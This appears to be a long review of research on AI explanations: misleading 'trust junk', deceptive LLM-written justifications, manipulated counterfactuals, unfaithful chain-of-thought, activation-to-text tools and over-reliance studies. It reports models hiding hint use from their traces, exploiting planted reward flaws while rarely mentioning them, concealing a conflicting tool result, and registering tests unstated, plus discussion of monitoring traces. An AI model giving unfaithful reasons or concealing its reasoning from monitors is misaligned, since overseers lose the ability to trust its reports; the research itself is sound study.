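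The researchers recruited 83 people online and asked each of them to judge eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a few words about where the model came from. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. These profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. The researchers borrow the term "trust junk" from earlier work to describe material like this, which raises trust without telling people anything useful about the model.

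People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When they misjudged a candidate, they had followed the model 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. They also reported more trust in the model than the group that saw the least, and more satisfaction with the explanation than either of the other groups.

The effect on judgements of fairness was weaker. Participants who saw the least gave the model 3.9 out of 7 for racial fairness, while both other groups gave it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people who saw the least raised a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. No participant worked out exactly what the model was doing.

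Because the study had no group that saw a useful explanation, such as a statement that the model used only race and gender, it shows that irrelevant detail can raise trust in a bad model, but not that detail in general does. The bail experiment suggests that a frank explanation would have lowered trust, and *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) supports this. It tested visual explanations from five tools, including LIME and SHAP, on people without expertise in machine learning. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias. But when the researchers redesigned the visualizations so that people perceived less bias, trust rose even though comprehension stayed high. A designer can therefore expose a model's bias or play it down by changing how the explanation is displayed.

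### Good reasons for wrong answers

Language models make it easy to write a persuasive case for almost any answer. Several recent experiments have tested whether such cases mislead people. The explanations in these experiments argue that an answer is right rather than describe how a model reached it, so the experiments are about plausibility, not faithfulness.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 questions each, on subjects from medicine to mathematics. Each question came with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong, and a language model had written the explanations for the wrong ones to defend them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

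The researchers summarize the effect as a trust miscalibration gap:

ΔT = average trust with the adversarial explanation − average trust with the benign one

The gap is people's trust in wrong answers that come with adversarial explanations, minus their trust in right answers that come with benign ones. It should be strongly negative for well-informed people. A gap of zero means that they trust wrong answers as much as right ones, and a positive gap means that they trust wrong answers more.

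Across all the questions, participants trusted right answers only slightly more than wrong ones, with average ratings of 4.75 and 4.38. In about 65% of their ratings, they said they had based their trust on the explanation. In those cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference small enough to be chance. When they said they had relied on what they already knew, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

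On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (an average of 3.69 against 4.98). On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more, by about 0.2 points. They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). Explanations written in an expert style, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics, tended to win more trust than flattering or emotional ones.

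Fan and colleagues conclude that persuasive explanations keep trust high when the AI is wrong. Their design cannot quite establish this, because nobody saw an answer without an explanation. People who know little about medicine might trust a wrong medical answer just as much without one. The study also measured trust with ratings, so it does not show how often people would have acted on the wrong answers.

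In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) compared AI verdicts given with and without an explanation. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise the rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. Some of the verdicts were wrong, and for those GPT-3 had written reasons that supported the wrong answer.

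A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the verdict had more than twice the effect of the reason, but the reason clearly made the deception more effective.

People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no more resistant to deceptive explanations than others, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe it after reading such an explanation. When the reason given would not have supported the verdict even if it were true, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less than when the logic was sound. For true headlines, faulty logic made no significant difference.

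Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not registered this comparison in advance, and the rating scale may explain part of the difference. Somebody who rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three, so a deceptive explanation can change the rating more. The researchers had also selected the explanations for quality, and they measured beliefs only moments after people read them. On the other hand, GPT-3 is now an old model, and newer ones can write much more convincing arguments.

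An explanation need not even contain an argument. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, asked 50 people to choose a route on a map that showed the travel time for each option. An AI agent then recommended a route that served its own interests and was typically longer, and participants could change their choice. The agents differed in what they wrote:

- One wrote at length about traffic signals, topography and the like, which was all true but gave no new information.
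- Another compared its route only with slower ones.
- A third recited general formulas for distance and speed.
- A fourth praised the driver's refined taste.

Of the 50 participants, 44 (88%) changed their minds at least once. That figure overstates how persuasive the agents were, because each person made several choices. Somebody who gives in only one time in five has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries. On single choices, the long-winded agent and the one with the selective comparison each succeeded more than 43% of the time, the one that used flattery 18%, and the one that used formulas 15%. An agent that recommended a bad route without any explicit explanation, and only listed the routes in a table by speed, succeeded 10.7% of the time.

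A recommendation alone changed some minds, and two of the four kinds of text changed far more. The comparison is imperfect because the table also made it easier to see which route was fastest, and little was at stake in an imaginary drive. But the map showed the travel times throughout, and people still gave up faster routes for reasons that contained almost no information. Psychologists call such a text a placebic explanation.

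### Who has a motive?

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations where the people involved want the same thing from those where their interests conflict. A developer debugging a model for an employer has every reason to look for the most revealing explanation. A bank that has refused a loan is better off giving an explanation that leaves nothing to contest, because the applicant could use a more revealing one to argue that the refusal was discriminatory. Bordt and colleagues point out that most legal demands for explanations arise where interests conflict, while much of the technical research assumes that everyone wants the same thing.

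The bank could give a misleading explanation without lying. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) used ten programs to generate counterfactual explanations for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One program found nothing, and the others gave widely varying explanations. By switching between programs, a lender could get any of the 14 features into the explanation. Some programs also let the user choose which features an explanation may mention. If the bank excludes sex and ethnicity, the program will never report that either made a difference, even though everything it does report will be correct.

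Goethals and colleagues describe three motives for manipulating explanations. One is to avoid liability, as when a carmaker picks the explanation of a crash that blames the driver. Another is to promote a belief, as when a group that wants stricter immigration rules publishes only the parts of a model's explanation that link successful integration to language skills, and omits the part about government support. The third is profit. A rejected job applicant might see an explanation that knowing the programming language Python would have secured an interview, next to an advertisement for a Python course. A company could also discriminate through its explanations alone, by giving favoured applicants advice they can follow and giving others reasons they can't act on, such as their age.

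These hypothetical scenarios show that companies have the means and sometimes a reason to mislead, but not how often they do. Correll and colleagues warn that designers can also produce trust junk without intending to deceive anyone, by adding charts that look informative.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

Researchers can check a company's explanations when they control the facts that the explanations are supposed to report. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues did this for Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, and found its explanations of advertisements often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Quartz reported in *Why am I seeing this?* that explanations could be incorrect for advertisements that the researchers had placed themselves without specifying a location. Another concern was that malicious advertisers could hide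 their real targeting. Facebook replied that it aims to catch such attempts when it reviews advertisements before publication.

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used automated accounts to check the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. For 34% of the videos recommended to one account, TikTok's explanation was "You commented on similar videos", which was false because the account had never commented on anything. The percentage may no longer hold, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date.

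Neither audit shows that a company meant to deceive its users. A false reason might come from a programming error or a generic template, and outsiders who see only the explanation cannot tell whether the company intended it to mislead.

The same uncertainty arises in a case much closer to the bank's. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. When she asked about her score, the agency gave her one that indicated excellent creditworthiness, according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*. She went to the data protection authority and then to court. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The customer could see that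 something was wrong because an excellent score did not fit a refusal, but she would have had no such clue if the agency had given her a low score with a plausible but false reason.

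## Do language models report how they reached their answers?

A language model can give a plausible but false reason for its answer even when nobody intends to mislead. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, then adjust it so that its answers please human raters or pass automatic checks. Neither step compares the model's stated reasons with the computation behind its answer, so a false explanation that reads well can receive as much reward as a true one.

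An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. A reasoning trace, usually called a chain of thought, comes first, and the model processes it along with the question as it continues writing. The trace can therefore influence the answer, but so can anything in the question that the trace leaves out. Many researchers rely on traces anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers about traces and found that about 21.7% contained methods or safety arguments that would fail if traces did not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

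### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, a complete account of the model's reasoning should mention the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of whether models report what influenced their answers. In one version, the researchers showed a model several solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). On the next question, the model often chose (A) even when (A) was wrong, and wrote an argument for that choice. Such hints cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the hinted answers, and only one mentioned the hint.

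Those models had no special training in reasoning before they answered. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two that did, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer:

faithfulness = traces that mention relying on the hint / answers that switched to the hinted option

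"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested models on questions that included hints to an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the test checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. After a correction for switches that would have happened by chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For hints that involved misconduct, such as an answer that came from unauthorized access to a system, the rates were 20% and 29%. Further training on hard problems raised Claude's rates at first, but they levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

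In a related experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that rewarded certain wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks, they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their reasoning traces. The commentary *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* suggests calling this "falsification", because the model justified its answer with a false explanation. The training rewarded only the answer, so giving a false explanation did not reduce the model's reward.

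Newer work has looked for evidence of hint use in the model's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are simple classifiers that read this activity, to predict whether the model would use the hint. Before the model began writing its trace, the probes were as accurate as another language model that had read the whole trace. Once the trace was finished, the probes were more accurate. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues likewise trained a classifier on internal activity to find where a trace does not match the model's computation.

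Unfaithful traces also occur without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. A model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the reverse when the question swaps their order. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

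### Testing the stated reasons

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested models' stated reasons without planting anything. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, gave models 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 facts such as age, income and financial goals. For each client, the model chose one of 13 financial advisers and named the three facts that had most influenced its choice. In another task, the model rated the risk of 100 chatbot prompts from 1 to 5 and named the three risks that had most influenced each rating. The researchers told the model to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different, and whether that factor alone would decide it.

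The researchers then made those changes and ran the models again:

necessity of a factor = share of runs in which changing only that factor changes the output

sufficiency of a factor = share of runs in which the output stays the same when that factor remains and the other changeable information is gone

In the loan example, missed payments would be necessary for the refusal if the bank would have approved the loan given a clean record. They would be sufficient if the bank refused the loan knowing nothing else about the applicant.

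| | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor was more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor was more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

These are averages over three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four reasoning settings of GPT-5.4. In the adviser task, changing the strongest unnamed fact altered the recommendation 69.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the fact the model named first and 48.2% for the one it named third.

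The comparison is strict because it sets the strongest of 15 unnamed facts against the weakest of three named ones. As a group, the named facts had slightly higher necessity than the three strongest unnamed ones (0.584 against 0.561), so the explanations contained information. But someone who took them literally would often miss a fact that could change the outcome. In the risk task, models most often named jailbreak attempts (attempts to get a chatbot to break its rules), but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings.

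More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which facts to name. In the adviser task, the share of its explanations that left out a more sufficient fact fell from 76% with reasoning off to 40% at the highest setting. Its ranking of the facts didn't improve as steadily.

The scores also depend on the size of the change. Pawar and colleagues usually replaced a client's fact with the most different value allowed, and smaller changes altered the output less often. The scores measure whether the model behaves as its explanation implies. A bank can check this without access to the model's internals, but the scores do not show how the model computed its choice.

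### How one model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model answered 95 without a reasoning trace. The researchers found two computations running in parallel. One used the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a total near 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

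When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This arithmetic is correct, so checking it for errors could not have revealed that the model had used a different method. The model could describe the school method because its training text contains many such descriptions, but it did the addition itself using whatever method the training process had found that produced correct sums.

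Since the model wrote this explanation after its answer, the example doesn't show that reasoning traces are unfaithful. The evidence about the model's internals is also indirect, because the researchers traced the computation in a substitute network that imitates the original and has parts they can label. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare this to using model organisms in biology, where a finding applies to the original only if the substitute resembles it in the relevant ways.

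Researchers can check such a tracing by changing a component it identifies and running the original model. In another case from the same research, they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the tracing showed a "Texas" component active before the answer "Austin". When they replaced that component with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the tracing had been wrong, the change it predicted would probably not have happened.

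### When the model has to write it down

Some researchers think that hint tests make traces look less faithful than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that omits a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful, because a network's computation may not be expressible as a neat series of steps. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that the experiment by Turpin and colleagues refutes a naive picture in which the question produces the trace and the trace alone produces the answer.

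This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but omissions can still do harm, because an applicant cannot challenge a factor that the bank's letter leaves out. According to earlier work cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because their traces leave out key factors.

A better argument for traces is that a model has to write out long calculations. A language model produces each word in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in a row before it has to pass intermediate results through the text. Following a professor's hint takes hardly any steps, so the model can do it without writing anything down. A LessWrong commenter made this point in reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* and argued that the paper's result should not much lower hopes of catching dangerous plans in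 traces. A model working out how to behave in training so that its developers would not modify it might need many successive steps, and would then have to write some of them down.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, took a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It compared the trace to a scratchpad that a model uses to remember and plan, and its experiments suggested that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites METR's work and another 2025 study as evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well.

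Even when a model needs its trace to reach an answer, the trace may not mean what it appears to mean. The same paper reports a proposal to treat traces as part of the computation, stored outside the model, instead of as messages to a reader. On that view, the words could help the model reach its answer without accurately describing how. The paper also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so a single trace may contain both text that helped produce the answer and text that did not.

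Researchers can test whether a model needed its reasoning trace by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, inserted mistakes or reworded them, and models often gave the same answer anyway. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions the objection that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. This objection matters more for some purposes than others. For example, if removing a step never changes the answer, a loan officer has good reason not to treat that step as grounds for the decision, whatever is happening inside the model.

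The amount of reasoning a model has to write down also changes as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A task that required a model to write out its reasoning in 2025 may therefore no longer do so.

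### Translating internal activity into text

If traces reveal less, researchers can try to read the model's activations instead, which are lists of numbers. Sparse autoencoders split these lists into entries that someone still has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built at Anthropic that describes activations in sentences.

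The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the recovered activation *ĥ* as close as possible to the original by minimizing the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

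The researchers compare this error with the error from guessing the average activation, h̄, every time:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The versions for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

One case shows why such a tool could be useful. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, so a reader would assume the tool had returned 491. The translated activations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate trace of the computation supported this, because components for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem.

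The separate tracing matters because a description can be false and still allow good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that the training rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it explains what the activation does. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the applicant lives in Leeds" whenever the activation encoded a low income. The reconstructor could learn that this sentence stood for a low income and restore the activation perfectly, even if the applicant lived in Cardiff.

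*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Chalnev that gives some evidence for this worry. Chalnev tested a similar tool, and its descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes were better at classifying the same activations, and Chalnev concluded that the high score was weak evidence that the descriptions were good.

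Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the verbalizer made many false statements. When the model was processing a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer might name a source that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different training signal that limits the growth of false claims in three families of open models.

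To check whether the verbalizer was using a secret code, the Anthropic researchers reworded its descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the meaning of the sentences seems to matter more than their exact wording. But the false sentence about Leeds would also pass this test, because rewording or translating a sentence doesn't change whether it is true.

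They also used the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. While Claude was writing a couplet, the verbalizer's text suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to Claude's activation:

Δ = reconstruction of edited text − reconstruction of original text

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and Claude's line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead, although the method worked only about half the time. Because the edit might just have made those words more likely, another test used a prompt that asked for an odd number but said that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude choose odd numbers more often, even though the edit did not mention any number to output. Šekrst and Geld accept that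 this ties the activation to the choice, but point out that the activation could encode the task's instructions instead of a belief about rewards.

A similar ambiguity affects the tool's use in safety testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to check whether Claude registers that it is being tested even when it doesn't write this. They sampled 50 points from each response and flagged the response if any of the translations referred to a test. The tool flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Claude's written text never mentioned a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, as they should if the tool detects awareness of testing. But Šekrst and Geld note that an activation that tracked artificial wording or a benchmark's formatting would respond in the same way. The tool can also miss cases. On one evaluation, Claude mentioned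 a test in more responses than the tool flagged, partly because the 50 points covered so little of a long response.

The most convincing checks use evidence from outside the tool. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the tool's translations suggested that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it switched languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later confirmed this by finding prompts in the training data that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

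Researchers can check individual statements when they know what an activation contains. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses invented stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so every detail has a known value. Known answers are much harder to get for a model's reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims only about the text Claude had read, not about its reasoning.

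Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, described the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". In a more measured update seven months later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it hard to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but was finding it easier to translate the model's activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

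## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong answers?

An explanation can do harm, even if nobody designed it to mislead, by making people more likely to accept a wrong output. Researchers test for this by giving people the same AI advice with and without explanations and comparing their decisions. They have to separate the results for right and wrong advice, because an explanation that makes people accept both more often will improve some decisions and worsen others.

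Suppose a bank's model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 70 of the 80 right outputs and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, and so decides 78 applications correctly. With explanations, the officer accepts 75 right outputs and 16 wrong ones, which makes 79 correct decisions. Accuracy has hardly moved, but the officer now accepts four more of the model's mistakes. In general,

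change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × h

where p is how often the AI is right, g is the gain in accuracy when it is right and h is the loss when it is wrong. For the loan officer, g is 5 out of 80 (6.25 points) and h is 4 out of 20 (20 points), so the change is 5 − 4 = 1 point.

### When people are as good as the AI

Many early experiments found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight of them and found that in every one the AI would have done better alone than with a person making the final decision. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than they are, people can improve just by agreeing with it more often, whether or not the explanations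 help them think.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two of their three tasks, participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and people in pilot studies were right on 87% for beer and 85% for books. The third task used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

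About 100 people worked under each condition. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and the other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the program highlighted the words that LIME picked out as having most influenced the AI. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the answers, drawing on a test-preparation book. Participants earned money for each correct answer, and on the reviews they got a bonus only if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

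On the beer reviews, people scored 0.82 alone and the AI scored 0.84. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 0.89, higher than either alone. Adding explanations gave 0.88, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the other two tasks, the AI's advice also helped, and adding explanations brought no significant improvement.

The flat average hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people who saw explanations did 5% better than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. Participants got feedback after every review, and those who judged books were the most likely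 to say they had ignored the AI. This account is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it.

The researchers also tried to design better explanations. One version explained the AI's two likeliest answers instead of one. Another, called adaptive, gave the second explanation only when the AI was unsure. People did agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews where it was least confident, so people who only became more suspicious would have rejected a lot of good advice. Adaptive explanations that a researcher selected by hand did no better than those from LIME. Yet 70% of the people who saw the handpicked ones for beer reviews called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores.

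### Explanations written by a language model

Highlighted words are a crude explanation, and a language model that writes out its reasons might do better. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested written explanations on 320 people in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants judged either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. All saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67–76% of the time. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

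The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Reliance differed significantly between the groups, but accuracy did not. Only neutral explanations raised reliance significantly above the level seen with predictions alone. Persuasive explanations came close, and extremely persuasive ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, seemed to have less effect.

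More reliance on an AI that is usually right should help a little. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people's acceptance of both its right and wrong predictions rises by 5 percentage points, accuracy should rise by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. An experiment with 40 people in each group could easily miss a gain of that size. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found another possible reason for the lack of a measured gain. Acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and the explanations seem to have weakened that ability.

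The clearest evidence of harm comes from medicine. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Their earlier working paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, describes the method. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again, with payment based on how close they came to the truth. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw a reason for it, for instance that pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white cell count pointed to a particular diagnosis.

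Accuracy here means the probability that a student gave to the correct diagnosis. When the advice was right, explanations raised it from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When the advice was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. The advice was right in 73% of cases, so the net effect was

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

The working paper's title calls this a paradox, and the study's hypothesis was that explanations would do more harm with wrong advice than good with right advice. The opposite happened, and students with explanations did better overall. If both effects kept their measured sizes, explanations would be harmful on balance only if the AI was right less than 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) ≈ 44% of the time. A hospital that cared only about average accuracy should therefore have wanted the explanations.

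But the gain does not show that the explanations helped students judge the advice. Across all cases, students gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of about 68% without explanations and 71% with them. A student who always put all 100 points on the AI's recommendation would have scored about 73%. As in the studies that Bansal and colleagues criticized, people could improve by deferring to an AI that was more accurate than they were.

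The students' first answers make it possible to see who gained and who lost.

| First diagnosis | AI's advice | Before advice | After advice alone | After advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis. Explanations helped most when the AI's advice corrected a student's initial diagnosis, and did the most harm when it steered students away from a correct one. In the harmful cases, though, the advice alone lowered that probability by about 44 points and the explanation lowered it by another 14, so about three-quarters of the drop came from the advice.

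Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the students must have thought the AI was. If a student gives a diagnosis a probability of *q*, and the AI then recommends it, Bayes' theorem says that the new probability should be

qμ / [ qμ + (1 − q)(1 − μ)/4 ]

where μ is the AI's accuracy and the 4 spreads its errors over the other diagnoses. A student who starts with 20% on each diagnosis should therefore end with exactly μ on the one the AI recommends. If the student moves to 88%, the student is treating the AI as right 88% of the time. The paper's abstract reports that students treated explained advice as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, which is the figure for cases where the AI was right. But students who saw no explanation already overrated it by 10.9 points in those cases. The explanations added 4.3 points when the advice was right and about 3.4 when it was wrong, so they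 raised confidence in the AI almost evenly.

Telling people how unsure the AI was did not stop explanations from leading them to accept wrong answers. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's probabilities for several diagnoses. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw one recommendation, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. With explanations, students who saw probabilities were still more accurate after wrong advice (11.6%) than those who saw one recommendation (7.3%), because they deferred less to the AI even without explanations.

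People can over-rely on an AI that explains nothing. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people difficult questions in five experiments, set up so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the AI almost never did. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, the AI's verdict also accounted for more of the harm than the explanation attached to it. An organization that removes the explanations but keeps the advice will therefore still have most of the over-reliance.

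### One field experiment, three versions

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied the screening of real applications, whereas the studies so far used tasks that researchers had set up. In their study, 228 people (72 experts and 156 community volunteers) screened 48 entries to the 2024 health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. The screeners worked without AI help, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with the same kind of recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers call these rationales narratives and note that they do not reveal how GPT-4 reached its recommendation.

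The conclusions have changed across versions of the paper. The 2024 working paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, mostly reported how far people followed the AI. With the AI's help, screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Narratives made no difference where the AI's grounds were factual, but they made people follow its recommendations 12 points more often on matters of opinion. The paper warned that this could amount to uncritical acceptance. Even so, *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute on Harvard's own website, described the narratives as "particularly effective" because people were more likely to follow them.

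A conference version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), also assessed the quality of the decisions. Screeners with either kind of AI help did better than those without it, but narratives brought no improvement over bare recommendations. The researchers also saw signs that narratives led people to reject unusual entries with high potential.

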